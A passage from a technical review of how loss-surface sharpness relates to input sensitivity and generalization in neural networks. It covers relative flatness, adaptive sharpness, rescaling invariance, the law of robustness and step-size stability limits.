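The first-layer inequality has a counterpart at every later layer, because each layer also multiplies its weights by its own input. Let $h$ be the input to a layer with weight matrix $W_\ell$. The argument that Ma and Ying used for the first layer then gives

$$\|\nabla_h f\|\le\frac{\|W_\ell\|}{\|h\|}\,\|\nabla_{W_\ell}f\| .$$

Gamba and colleagues derive this extension and use the first-layer case to interpret their measurements. Ma and Ying bounded the weight gradient by a quantity that grows with the number of weights, so their bound rises steadily with width and can't reproduce a peak. Gamba and colleagues instead use the measured trace, which does peak. The inequality then relates one measured peak to another, but no theorem in the paper predicts that the trace will peak. Another gap in the theory is weight sharing, which these convolutional networks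 use.

They also derive a bound on the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Let $\ell_i=\tfrac12(f(x_i)-y_i)^2$ be the loss on one example. By the chain rule, its gradient is the error times the gradient of the output, for inputs and weights alike:

$$\nabla_x\ell_i=(f(x_i)-y_i)\,\nabla_xf(x_i),\qquad \nabla_W\ell_i=(f(x_i)-y_i)\,\nabla_Wf(x_i).$$

Near an interpolating solution, replacing every squared error with the largest one, $2\ell_{\max}$, leads to

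$$\frac{\min_i\|x_i\|^2}{\|W_1\|^2}\cdot\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\|\nabla_x\ell_i\|^2\;\le\;2\,\ell_{\max}\,\mathrm{tr}(H),$$

up to a remainder that vanishes with the loss. At an exact fit $\ell_{\max}$ is zero, and so is every loss gradient on the left. The inequality becomes $0\le0$, whether the function has a slope of 1 or of 1,000 at the training points.

Near an exact fit, the bound is useful only if the errors are of similar size. If the network misses every label by 0.001, the factor of $0.001^2$ appears on both sides and cancels, leaving the bound on the input gradient of the output. If it misses one label by 0.1 and the rest by 0.001, the right side uses $0.1^2$ for every example, which is 10,000 times too large for all but one of them. Bounds on the output itself avoid this problem.

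### Two measures of compression

Chen and colleagues measure how strongly a network's output compresses a small neighbourhood of each training input. Their *maximum local sensitivity* is the largest stretch of the input gradient, averaged over the training examples. Their *local volumetric ratio*, averaged in the same way, measures how the network changes the volume of a tiny cube around the input. For a network with $N$ outputs and more than $N$ inputs, the ratio at each training input is the product $\sigma_1\sigma_2\cdots\sigma_N$ of the singular values of the input gradient, which are its stretches along perpendicular directions.

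At an interpolating solution with squared error, both have upper bounds that contain the trace:

$$\text{sensitivity}\le\|W_1\|\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac1{\|x_i\|^2}}\;\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(H)},$$

$$\text{volume ratio}\le\frac1n\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{\|W_1\|^{2N}}{\|x_i\|^{2N}}}\;\left(\frac{n\,\mathrm{tr}(H)}{N}\right)^{N/2}.$$

The second bound is extremely loose. It replaces the product of the singular values with a power of their average square, which is accurate only when they are all equal. With one singular value of 1 and nine of 0.01, the product is $10^{-18}$, but the replacement is about $10^{-5}$. The bound also loosens as the number of examples grows. If all inputs have the same length, it contains a factor of $n^{(N-1)/2}$, which is a billion for 100 examples and ten outputs.

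Yet the logarithm of the measured volume ratio correlated positively with sharpness in every set of 100 networks that Chen and colleagues trained: VGG-11 networks on two classes of CIFAR-10, fully connected networks on FashionMNIST, and LeNets, an older convolutional design, on CIFAR-10. A bound this loose can hardly explain the correlation. In one series of training runs, with a batch size of 32, sharpness stopped falling after about 50,000 steps but the volume ratio kept falling, so something other than sharpness must also have been reducing the ratio.

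The sensitivity bound is tighter, but in the fully connected networks it correlated negatively with measured sensitivity. Chen and colleagues found that the correlation was still positive before the last step of the derivation, which replaces the gradient for the first-layer weights with the gradient for all the weights. That step also loosened the bound far more than any other.

The version of the inequality that sums over all layers largely avoids this problem. Its left side adds up the output's sensitivity to each layer's input, including the network's own input. The right side uses the sizes of all the weight matrices, and it correlated positively with the left in every experiment. This is better evidence that the inequality describes something real about trained networks. But the later layers alone can change the sum, so it doesn't have to follow the sensitivity to the network's own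 input.

The relationship also held on test images. The average squared weight gradient on these images rose during training and was even higher on images the network misclassified. Maximum local sensitivity followed the same trend. A network can thus become flatter on its training data while its weight gradient and input sensitivity grow on new images.

### Input sensitivity and test accuracy

Researchers had linked input sensitivity to accuracy before the work on sharpness at the threshold. Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, trained thousands of fully connected networks on four image datasets and, for most comparisons, kept only those with 100% training accuracy. One of their surveys covered 2,160 such networks on CIFAR-10. They measured the derivative $J$ of the predicted class probabilities with respect to the input, averaging its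 size over test images. If each input entry receives independent noise of small variance $\varepsilon$, the expected squared change in the probabilities is about $\varepsilon\|J\|_F^2$, where $\|J\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $J$. This measures sensitivity to random changes, which can be low even when small changes in a few specific directions would alter the probabilities greatly.

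Novak and colleagues found that lower input sensitivity correlated with better test accuracy across a wide range of widths, depths and training methods. Random labels and full-batch training raised sensitivity, while data augmentation lowered it. The full-batch result matches what Keskar and colleagues inferred from their sharpness measurements, but Novak and colleagues measured input sensitivity directly.

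Novak and colleagues' sensitivity measure depends on both how fast the network's scores change and how confident the network is. With two classes, the derivative of a probability $q$ is $q(1-q)$ times the derivative of the score difference. This factor is 0.25 at $q=0.5$ and about 0.01 at $q=0.99$, so a confident network has a lower measured sensitivity even if its scores change just as fast. Novak and colleagues report that the derivative of the scores alone predicted accuracy less well.

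*Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity* (2020) extended the comparison to convolutional networks and found that sensitivity to random input changes predicted the test loss even before training. An untrained network has not yet reached a minimum, so at least part of the correlation must come from the network's design and initial weights rather than from sharpness.

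Low sensitivity and accuracy also do not always occur together, as experiments with noisy labels show. In *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation*, Gamba, Englesson and colleagues (2022) trained convolutional networks of widths 1 to 64 for 4,000 epochs on CIFAR-10 with 20% noisy labels, and analysed the training images with correct and randomized labels separately. They built paths of increasingly altered versions of each training image by treating each colour channel as a matrix and deleting more and more of its smallest singular values, which removes fine detail. They averaged the accuracy, the loss and the input gradient of the loss along these paths, comparing predictions with the training label even when it was wrong.

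Near the interpolation threshold, at width 15, the loss rose steeply around the training images, and most steeply around those with noisy labels. The widest networks had a low, flat loss around both correctly labelled and mislabelled images. Because these networks were smoother, they gave wrong answers over a larger region, confidently assigning the wrong label to the mislabelled image and to the altered versions around it. By contrast, the predictors that Haas and colleagues built fit each noisy label with a narrow spike and return to the correct answer right beside it.

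When a network fits its training data exactly, the input gradient of the loss is small at the training points however steep the function is, so measurements there are weak evidence of smoothness. The averages along the paths are more convincing, because a low loss on altered images means that the prediction stays the same there. ResNets with the Adam optimizer, batch normalization and data augmentation showed the same pattern, although accuracy dropped and the loss became steeper along the longest paths.

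Two further experiments separated smoothness from accuracy. In the first, Gamba and colleagues picked 20 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 and corrupted 80% of the labels in each. Wider networks again had a smoother loss around both clean and noisy training images. The test error showed double descent on the untouched classes, but not on the corrupted ones. In the second, they randomized every label in CIFAR-10. The input gradient of the loss still peaked near the threshold and fell with greater width, while test accuracy stayed near chance at every width. Smoothness extends training labels to nearby images, so it helps on new images only when most of those labels are correct.

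### The law of robustness

There is also a theoretical reason to expect smoother exact fits from larger models, and it doesn't involve the Hessian. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that a model with $p$ parameters that fits $n$ noisy examples in $d$ dimensions must have a Lipschitz constant of order at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}} .$$

The law requires that the labels contain noise and that the model fit them more closely than the noise level, as an interpolating solution does. The output must also depend smoothly on the parameters, so that a small change in the parameters can't produce an entirely different function. The inputs must satisfy *isoperimetry*, meaning that any function with a small Lipschitz constant takes nearly the same value on almost all of them. Points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere have this property.

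The proof weighs the number of available functions against the chance that any one of them fits the noise. Fix a function with Lipschitz constant $K$ before drawing the data. Isoperimetry keeps its values within about $K/\sqrt d$ of a constant on most inputs of length about 1. To follow the noise in $n$ labels, these small variations would have to line up with it by luck, which has a probability of about $e^{-nd/K^2}$. A smooth family with $p$ parameters contains roughly $e^p$ functions that differ noticeably from each other. One of them is likely to fit only if $p$ is at least about $nd/K^2$, which rearranges to the law. (Constants and logarithms are left out here.)

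CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 numbers each, so $nd$ is about 154 million. If the images satisfied the assumptions and were scaled to length 1, the law would give these orders of magnitude:

| Parameters $p$ | $\sqrt{nd/p}$ |
|---|---|
| 50,000, one per image | 55 |
| 1.56 million, the widest convolutional network of Gamba and colleagues | 9.9 |
| 11.2 million, their widest ResNet | 3.7 |
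| 154 million, $d$ per image | 1 |

One parameter per example can be enough to fit the labels, but a smooth fit needs about $d$ times as many. However, real images probably vary in far fewer than 3,072 independent ways. If the effective dimension were 30, $nd$ would be 1.5 million, and the widest convolutional network would have enough parameters for a Lipschitz constant of order 1.

Gamba and colleagues present their results in both papers as support for the law. The law agrees with the fall in input sensitivity beyond the threshold, but it is a lower bound on the worst-case slope, and they measured average gradients. The law also applies to every sufficiently close fit, whatever method found it, so it implies that a small model must be brittle without implying that a large one will be smooth. For example, the $\sin(20\pi x)$ solution to the five-point example remains available however many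 parameters one adds.

*Does Order Matter* (2026) cites later work that extends the bound from squared error to a family of losses that includes the common ones for classification. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, dropped the isoperimetry assumption and proved a bound of order $\sqrt{n/p}$ for any distribution of inputs in a bounded region. This bound is much weaker because it lacks the factor $d$. For the widest convolutional network on CIFAR-10 it gives about 0.18, which is hardly a restriction. They also proved that for some distributions every exact fit to noisy labels has a Lipschitz constant of order at least $n^{1/d}$, regardless of model size. In high dimensions this matters only for enormous datasets, since $n^{1/d}$ stays close to 1 until $n$ grows exponentially with $d$.

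## Why the same function can have different sharpness

In a ReLU network, infinitely many weight settings compute the same function, and some are far sharper than others. They are all equally brittle, because brittleness depends only on the function, but their raw sharpness also depends on the particular weights.

### Rescaling the layers

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard form of this objection. For any positive number $\alpha$, $\mathrm{relu}(\alpha z)=\alpha\,\mathrm{relu}(z)$. A *rescaling*, which multiplies all the weights in one layer by $\alpha$ and divides all the weights in the next layer by $\alpha$, therefore leaves the output unchanged for every input.

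A rescaling stretches the loss surface along the first layer's weights and squeezes it along the second layer's. The curvature in the first group of directions falls by a factor of $\alpha^2$, and in the second group it rises by the same factor. If $T_1$ and $T_2$ are the two layers' shares of the trace, the new trace is

$$\frac{T_1}{\alpha^2}+\alpha^2T_2 .$$

Suppose $T_1=400$ and $T_2=1$, so that the trace is 401. Rescaling with $\alpha=100$ raises it to about 10,000, while $\alpha^2=20$ lowers it to 40. Rescaling these two layers can make the minimum arbitrarily sharp, but it can't reduce the trace below $2\sqrt{T_1T_2}$, which is 40 here.

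Dinh and colleagues prove that any minimum with a nonzero Hessian can be rescaled, without changing the function, so that the Hessian's largest eigenvalue exceeds any chosen number. Measuring the loss over a larger region doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose sharpness is measured as the highest loss within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the minimum. The first layer can be shrunk to length $\varepsilon$ and the second enlarged to compensate. The search region then includes the point where the first layer is zero and the network outputs a constant. Dinh and colleagues found no such construction for a variant by Keskar and colleagues that searches only a random subspace of the weights.

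*Weight normalization* is the only method for which they claim that arbitrarily flat copies exist. It stores each weight vector as a length $s$ and a direction $v/\|v\|$. The length of $v$ has no effect on the function, but multiplying $v$ by 10 divides the curvature with respect to $v$ by 100.

Ma and Ying's inequality still holds after rescaling because it also includes the norm of the first-layer weights. Its right-hand side is proportional to $\|W_1\|^2$ times the trace. Rescaling changes this product to $\|W_1\|^2(T_1+\alpha^4T_2)$. The bound is tightest when $\alpha$ is close to zero, where the trace is very large, as in the one-neuron example where the minimum is sharp and the bound is almost exact.

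Dinh and colleagues raise a similar objection to input gradients. If a network takes pixel values from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, its input gradients are 255 times smaller, though its output for each image is unchanged. This objection is less damaging than the one to sharpness, because anyone who asks about brittleness has to state what counts as a small change to the input, which fixes the units. There is no comparable reason to prefer one scaling of the weights over another.

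### Which weights training reaches

The rescaling argument shows that extreme weights exist, but training may never come near them. Granziol (2020), in *Flatness is a False Friend*, replies that nobody changes the parameterization during training in practice, so the argument may have no practical effect. Granziol also points out that rescaling changes gradients as well as Hessians. A suitable $\alpha$ turns a tiny gradient into a huge one that points almost entirely along one layer. Taken strictly, the argument would therefore also count against gradient descent, which finds good solutions.

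The comparison with gradient descent is weaker than it looks because gradients are only used to find a way downhill, while sharpness is used to rank finished networks. *Fisher-Rao Metric, Geometry, and Complexity of Neural Networks* (Liang, Poggio and colleagues, 2017) notes that bad scaling can also harm gradient descent when it argues for a training method that rescaling doesn't affect.

The point about training is stronger. Gradient descent with small steps preserves the balance between neighbouring layers, so the starting weights largely determine the scaling. Two runs of the same network from similar starting weights should then be comparable. But researchers often compare runs that differ in weight decay (a penalty on large weights) or other settings that change the scale.

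Differences in weight scale also distort sharpness measurements in ordinary training, where nobody rescales the network on purpose. *Normalized Flat Minima* (2019) compared networks trained on true labels with networks trained on random labels. The raw trace of the Hessian separated the two groups less clearly than a version that accounts for weight size. In larger networks with normalization layers, which standardize the values passing through the network, the raw trace did not separate them at all.

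One response is to report weight size alongside sharpness. *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) argues that sharpness alone can't ensure good performance on new data, but that a theoretical bound can combine it with the norm of the weights. The gain in practice has been modest. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) cites an earlier study of over 10,000 trained models, in which two measures that combined sharpness and weight size had rank correlations of 0.360 and 0.398 with generalization, where 1 would be a perfect ranking.

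### Relative flatness

Other researchers built the size of the weights into the measure itself. Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2020), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, start from the same product of weights and inputs as Ma and Ying. Let $h$ be the input to some layer and $W$ its weight matrix. Since $W(h+Ah)=(W+WA)h$ for any matrix $A$, a proportional change to the layer's input has the same effect as a proportional change to its weights. This leads to the measure

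$$\kappa=\sum_{s,s'}(w_s\cdot w_{s'})\,\mathrm{tr}(H_{s,s'}),$$

where $w_s$ is row $s$ of $W$ and $H_{s,s'}$ contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to rows $s$ and $s'$. Despite the name *relative flatness*, a large $\kappa$ means a sharp minimum.

At an exact fit with squared error and a single output, the formula simplifies. Let $g$ again be the vector of derivatives of the output with respect to the entries of $Wh$. The trace of $H_{s,s'}$ is then the average of $g_sg_{s'}\|h\|^2$ over the training examples. Summing over all pairs of rows gives $\|W^\top g\|^2\|h\|^2$, and $W^\top g$ is the gradient of the output with respect to $h$. Hence

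$$\kappa=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\|h_i\|^2\,\|\nabla_hf(x_i)\|^2 .$$

For the first layer, $h$ is the network's input, so $\kappa$ is the average squared input gradient weighted by squared input length. This turns Ma and Ying's inequality into an equation. For the steep neuron with a bias, $\kappa$ is $s^2$, although the trace could stay at 2.83 for every slope $s$. But the first-layer measure no longer gives independent evidence about input sensitivity, and one could measure the input gradient directly without computing the Hessian.

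Researchers often apply relative flatness to the final classification layer instead, where $h$ is the features that the earlier layers computed. A low $\kappa$ there means the output is insensitive to small changes in the features at the training points, but the earlier layers can still turn a small change in the input into a large change in the features.

Relative flatness doesn't change when one multiplies a whole layer by a constant and divides another by the same constant. It also doesn't change when one rescales single neurons this way, except those that produce $h$. Petzka and colleagues remove this exception by first dividing each feature by its spread over the training sample. Adding the same vector to every row of a softmax layer doesn't change the predicted probabilities or $\kappa$, but it does change the simpler product $\|W\|^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H)$.

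Petzka and colleagues prove that, at a minimum, random changes of relative size $\delta$ to the features raise the loss by about $\delta^2\kappa/2m$ on average, where $m$ is the number of features. To draw a conclusion about accuracy, they assume that such changes don't alter the correct label. They tested this assumption on synthetic data by moving the classes closer together, so that labels changed over shorter distances. As they did this, the correlation between relative flatness and the gap between training and test loss weakened until it disappeared.

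They also compared 110 minima of LeNet5, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. The runs differed in starting weights, step size, batch size and training method. Relative flatness correlated more strongly with the generalization gap than did the trace of the Hessian, the norm of the weights or the Fisher–Rao norm.

### The Fisher–Rao norm

Liang and colleagues looked for a measure that is the same for every network of a given depth that computes the same function. Consider a ReLU network without biases and with $D$ layers of weights. If every weight grows by 1%, the output grows by about $D$%, whatever the function looks like. The *Fisher–Rao norm* measures how strongly the loss $\ell$ responds to such proportional growth:

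$$\|W\|_{\mathrm{fr}}^2=\mathbb E\big[(W\cdot\nabla_W\ell)^2\big]=D^2\,\mathbb E\left[\left(\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial f}\,f\right)^2\right].$$

The right-hand side contains only the depth, the outputs and the labels. Any two weight settings of the network that compute the same function therefore have the same norm, even if they are not rescalings of each other, whereas their relative flatness may differ.

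But the norm doesn't distinguish between interpolating solutions. With squared error, $\partial\ell/\partial f$ is the error on an example, so the norm over the training data is zero at an exact fit. Liang and colleagues also consider a version that draws the labels from a noise model around the network's own output. The squared norm is then proportional to $D^2$ times the average squared output, which on the training inputs is also the same for every exact fit, since each one outputs the training labels.

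On new inputs, the second version measures the size of the outputs, not how quickly they change. A function that switches between 1 and $-1$ a thousand times has the same average squared output as one that switches once. So although the Fisher–Rao norm handles rescaling well, it is a poor tool for studying brittleness. It also had the weakest correlation in the LeNet5 comparison.

### Adaptive sharpness

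Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *ASAM*, keep the idea of searching for the highest loss near the final weights, but let the search region scale with the weights. Their *adaptive sharpness* is

$$\max_{\|T_W^{-1}u\|\le\rho}L(W+u)-L(W),\qquad T_W=\mathrm{diag}(|w_1|,\dots,|w_p|).$$

The radius $\rho$ limits how much the weights can change relative to their sizes. With the maximum norm, $\rho=0.1$ lets each weight change by up to 10%.

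Suppose the model is $f(x)=w_1w_2x$, the loss is $\tfrac12(f(x)-y)^2$, and the only training example is $x=1$ with label $y=1$. The weights $(1,1)$ and $(3,\tfrac13)$ compute the same function, and both fit the example exactly. If each weight can move by up to 0.1, the highest loss is 0.022 starting from the first setting and 0.059 from the second. If each can move by up to 10%, the product $w_1w_2$ reaches at most 1.21 from either setting, so the highest loss is 0.022 for both.

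Adaptive sharpness doesn't change under any rescaling that multiplies individual weights by positive constants and preserves the function. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) shows that this covers the usual rescalings of convolutional networks and vision transformers. But transformers have other symmetries. Their attention scores depend on the weight matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ only through the product $W_QW_K^\top$, so replacing $W_Q$ with $W_QM$ and $W_K$ with $W_K(M^{-1})^\top$ leaves the scores unchanged for any invertible matrix $M$. This replacement generally changes adaptive sharpness unless $M$ only rescales or reorders the columns. In practice, Kwon and colleagues also add a small constant to each $|w_i|$ for numerical stability, which makes the invariance to rescaling approximate.

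Adaptive sharpness has a connection to input sensitivity as well. Andriushchenko and colleagues show that, for a small random change, its average-case version is about $\tfrac12\rho^2\sum_kH_{kk}w_k^2$. At an exact fit with squared error, the sum contains the first-layer terms $g_j^2x_k^2w_{jk}^2$. With $q$ neurons in the first layer, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_kx_{ik}^2\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_k}(x_i)\right)^2\le q\sum_kH_{kk}w_k^2 .$$

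The bound no longer has a separate factor for the size of the first layer. But it loosens as the layer gets wider, and it doesn't apply to pixels whose value is zero.

Kwon and colleagues intended adaptive sharpness to predict the gap between training and test loss. Across networks with different batch sizes, step sizes, weight decay and dropout, the rank correlation with this gap was 0.636 for adaptive sharpness and 0.174 for ordinary sharpness. When only weight decay varied, the correlation was 0.534 for adaptive sharpness and $-0.297$ for ordinary sharpness, which means ordinary sharpness ranked the networks in the wrong order more often than not. This is further evidence that scale differences matter in ordinary training.

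The advantage didn't carry over to larger models. Andriushchenko and colleagues measured adaptive sharpness in 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, and its correlation with test error was close to zero or negative. Across their experiments, adaptive sharpness correlated more strongly with training settings such as the step size than with accuracy.

Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) applied relative flatness and the Fisher–Rao norm to image classifiers in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*. Networks trained with weight decay, data augmentation or sharpness-aware minimization often had sharper minima than networks trained without them, and were more accurate and more robust to corrupted images. Mason-Williams and colleagues suggest that the sharper networks had learned more complex functions. Another possible cause is that these methods made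 the networks less confident, which could affect the measured sharpness because none of the invariant measures corrects for confidence.

### Confident classifiers look flat

With cross-entropy, multiplying a classifier's last layer by a number greater than one can lower its Hessian. If the network already classifies every training example correctly, this raises its confidence in the correct answers and lowers the loss, but doesn't change how it classifies any input. Unlike a rescaling, it changes the function, because the scores grow.

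The smallest example is a network with one weight, $f(x)=wx$, and one training input, $x=1$, in the positive class. The network predicts the positive class when $f$ is above zero, and its binary cross-entropy loss on this input is $\log(1+e^{-f})$.

| Weight $w$ | Loss | Hessian | $w^2$ times the Hessian | Input gradient | Distance to the class boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.105 | 0.420 | 2 | 1 |
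| 4 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.283 | 4 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 | 0.005 | 10 | 1 |

From the first row to the last, the minimum gets flatter (the Hessian falls by a factor of about 2,300) while the function gets steeper (the input gradient rises fivefold). The column with $w^2$ is both the relative flatness and, up to the factor $\tfrac12\rho^2$, the average-case adaptive sharpness of this model. It falls too, so correcting for weight size doesn't make sharpness track the input gradient. An attacker has to move the input by the same distance in all three cases.

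Deep networks behave similarly. Granziol argues that their curvature contains a product of weights, which grows polynomially, and a factor that shrinks exponentially as the scores grow, so the curvature eventually falls. Training tends to have this effect on its own. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) reports that sharpness drops late in training with cross-entropy, and explains that gradient descent can make the network more confident on all the correctly classified examples by enlarging the last layer.

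Weight decay works against this growth, so it should make minima sharper. Granziol tested this first with logistic regression on MNIST, a model without hidden layers. Its loss surface is convex, so it has no separate sharp and flat minima.

| Weight decay | Validation accuracy | Largest eigenvalue | Mean eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.48% | 12.26 | 0.0132 |
| 0.0001 | 94.00% | 14.17 | 0.0153 |
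| 0.0005 | 94.08% | 15.84 | 0.0171 |

The sharper solutions are slightly more accurate. In a network with one hidden layer of 100 units, weight decay again raised the Hessian's largest eigenvalue, and accuracy rose from 94.4% to 96.7%. Because of these results, Granziol rejects the Hessian as a guide to generalization, even though he defends it against the rescaling argument. Chen and colleagues accept this conclusion for cross-entropy.

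One remedy is to standardize the scores before computing the loss. *Normalized Flat Minima* proposed dividing each example's scores by their standard deviation across the classes, and Andriushchenko and colleagues adopted this. Multiplying the last layer by a constant then has no effect. But standardizing also changes the loss. With ten classes, the probability of the correct class can't exceed about 0.76, so the loss never approaches zero. The trained weights are also usually not at a minimum of the new loss, so worst-case sharpness at small radii depends more on the slope of the loss than on its curvature. In the comparison of 56 vision transformers, standardizing the scores didn't produce a useful correlation between sharpness and test error.

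Squared error avoids the problem because its second derivative with respect to the output is constant. For example, *Flatland* (2026) gives a lower bound on sharpness for one block of the Hessian that is positive with squared error but zero with cross-entropy.

### Comparing functions at their flattest

Vardhan and colleagues keep the ordinary trace and squared error, but compare each network only after rescaling it to be as flat as possible. They can do this because, under the rescaling formula, a rescaling can raise the trace without limit but can't lower it below a certain value.

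They study two-layer networks without biases, $f(x)=\sum_ja_j\,\sigma(\theta_j\cdot x)$, whose inputs are standard normal in $d$ dimensions. Their results without biases cover ReLU, leaky ReLU (which has a small slope instead of zero for negative inputs) and quadratic activations. Take a ReLU neuron whose inner weights $\theta_j$ have length 1. It is active on about half of the inputs, and their squared length is about $d$. If we multiply its inner weights by $\alpha$ and divide its outer weight by $\alpha$, its share of the trace is about

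$$\frac{\alpha^2}{2}+\frac{d\,a_j^2}{2\alpha^2}.$$

The minimum is at $\alpha^2=\sqrt d\,|a_j|$, where the share is $\sqrt d\,|a_j|$. The trace at the flattest rescaling is therefore of order

$$\sqrt d\,\sum_j|a_j| .$$

The sum also limits input sensitivity. The input gradient at any point is the sum of $a_j\theta_j$ over the active neurons, and each $\theta_j$ has length 1, so its length is at most $\sum_j|a_j|$. This bound holds on the whole input space, while Ma and Ying's first inequality covers only the training points.

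The comparison can be useful even if training doesn't end at the flattest rescaling. If each neuron's inner and outer weights end up equal in size, as they would after small-step gradient descent from tiny weights, then $\alpha^2=|a_j|$ and the neuron's share is $\tfrac12(1+d)|a_j|$. For $d=100$ this is about five times the minimum, and the factor is the same for every neuron, so the raw trace would rank networks in the same order as the trace at the flattest rescaling.

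The measure still depends on more than the function. Adding two identical neurons with opposite outer weights changes no output, but it raises $\sum_j|a_j|$.

Vardhan and colleagues prove two main results about exact fits. In both, the labels depend on only a few directions of the input, the number of training examples $n$ equals $d$, and there are at least as many neurons as examples.

The first result concerns networks that fit the data by memorizing it. Suppose the label depends only on the first input coordinate, but every neuron's output barely depends on that coordinate. With enough neurons, the network can still fit all the training labels using the other coordinates, but it will do badly on new data. It also needs much larger outer weights, because the labels are nearly unrelated to its neurons' outputs. Vardhan and colleagues prove that, for ReLU, the trace of such a network is at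 least of order $\sqrt n$ times the lowest possible order for any exact fit, even after the best rescaling. For $n=10{,}000$, that is a factor of about 100, leaving out constants and logarithms.

This rules out one class of bad solutions, those in which the inner weights are well separated and all their combinations are nearly perpendicular to the directions that matter. The class doesn't include networks in which some neurons point the right way and others memorize.

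The second result covers every exact fit whose trace is within a constant factor of the lowest. In these networks each $|a_j|$ is at most of order $1/m$, where $m$ is the number of neurons, so no single neuron dominates. The expected test loss then exceeds the best possible by at most about $n^{-\min(1/2,\,\epsilon_1,\,\epsilon_2)}$. The constants $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ come from the assumptions that a two-layer network can approximate the true function to within $m^{-1/2}n^{-1/2-\epsilon_1}$ and that the standard deviation of the label noise is below $m^{-1/2}n^{-1/2-\epsilon_2}$, again up to constants.

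These conditions are strict. With 500 examples and 5,000 neurons, the noise would have to be below about 0.0006 for labels of order 1. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to networks that fit substantially noisy labels, such as those in the double-descent experiments. Vardhan and colleagues acknowledge that strong noise makes every exact fit about as sharp as the bad ones. The theorem also requires a lot of data. If both constants are 0.1, halving the bound on the test loss takes about a thousand times as much.

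They also acknowledge that each result holds with high probability for a single network, and not for all networks at once. This matters because trained weights depend on the data. When $n=d$, the training inputs are almost surely linearly independent, so some direction $v$ satisfies $v\cdot x_i=-1$ for all of them. Add a ReLU neuron with inner weights $v$ and a huge outer weight. The neuron outputs zero at every training input, so the fit and the trace stay exactly the same. But it is active on half of all new inputs, where it can make the function as steep and as wrong as one likes. The formula $\sqrt d\sum_j|a_j|$ counts this neuron, but the Hessian doesn't register it. (With many more than $2d$ random inputs, such a direction almost never exists.)

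A similar problem affects Vardhan and colleagues' extension to networks with biases. Wen and colleagues' steep construction requires every input to be a corner of the smallest convex region containing them all. Gaussian inputs with $n=d$ almost surely meet this condition, although Vardhan and colleagues argue that they are unlikely to, because $d$ such points almost surely form a simplex, the higher-dimensional version of a triangle. ReLU networks with biases can therefore still have steep exact fits with the lowest possible trace.

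The experiments used $d=100$, $n=500$ and $m=5{,}000$. Unlike the theory, they had more examples than dimensions. Vardhan and colleagues set the networks' weights directly instead of training them. They drew random inner weights at 25 levels of alignment with the true directions, then computed the outer weights that fit the data exactly with the lowest trace after rescaling. They measured the error on 1,500 new inputs and averaged it over five random seeds.

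When the labels depended on a single direction, flatter solutions had lower test loss for leaky ReLU and quadratic activations. This often failed for ReLU, where some networks with little alignment fitted the data with small outer weights but still had a high test loss. Vardhan and colleagues attribute this to neurons whose outputs were too similar to satisfy one of their assumptions. When the labels were a sum of functions of five directions, the flattest solution had a low test loss with all three activations. When the labels depended on 50 directions in a way that a two-layer network can't approximate well, the flattest solution had a high test loss.

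The theorems also do not show that training finds the flattest solutions. Vardhan and colleagues note that gradient descent with large steps and sharpness-aware minimization both tend to reduce sharpness, but that neither is guaranteed to reach the flattest exact fit except in special models.

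## How step size and gradient noise limit sharpness

A gradient step is proportional to the slope of the loss, which is steep even close to a sharp minimum. If the minimum is too sharp for the step size, each step overshoots by more than the last, and the weights move away instead of settling. Training therefore excludes some sharp minima without any explicit penalty on sharpness.

### The limit for gradient descent

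Take a single weight $w$ and a minimum at $w^*$ with curvature $\lambda$. Close to the minimum, the gradient of the loss is about $\lambda(w-w^*)$. A gradient step of size $\eta$ then gives

$$w_{t+1}-w^*=(1-\eta\lambda)(w_t-w^*).$$

The distance to the minimum doesn't grow as long as the factor $1-\eta\lambda$ lies between $-1$ and 1. For positive $\lambda$ this means

$$\lambda\le\frac2\eta .$$

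With $\eta=0.1$, the curvature limit is 20. At a curvature of 15, the factor is $-0.5$, so each step crosses the minimum and lands half as far away on the other side. At a curvature of 21, the factor is $-1.1$, so a distance of 0.001 grows to about 14 after 100 steps.

With many weights, the same calculation applies separately along each eigenvector of the Hessian. The weights move away from the minimum if any eigenvalue is above $2/\eta$, so a *stable minimum* for gradient descent is one whose largest eigenvalue is at most $2/\eta$. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* illustrates this with a quadratic loss whose eigenvalues are 20 and 1. Gradient descent converges with $\eta=0.09$, where the limit is 22.2. With $\eta=0.11$ the limit is 18.2, so the weights diverge along the eigenvector with eigenvalue 20 while converging along the other.

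The limit depends on the training method as well as the step size. Momentum adds a fraction $\beta$ of the previous step to the current one. The standard version raises the limit to $(2+2\beta)/\eta$, which is 38 for $\eta=0.1$ and $\beta=0.9$. With the same settings, the limit for Nesterov's version is only 13.6.

A limit on the largest eigenvalue is rather weak for the argument about input sensitivity, because Ma and Ying's inequality contains the trace, which can be up to $n$ times the largest eigenvalue at an exact fit to $n$ examples. With 1,000 examples and $\eta=0.1$, gradient descent could settle at a minimum with a trace of 20,000.

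### What small batches add

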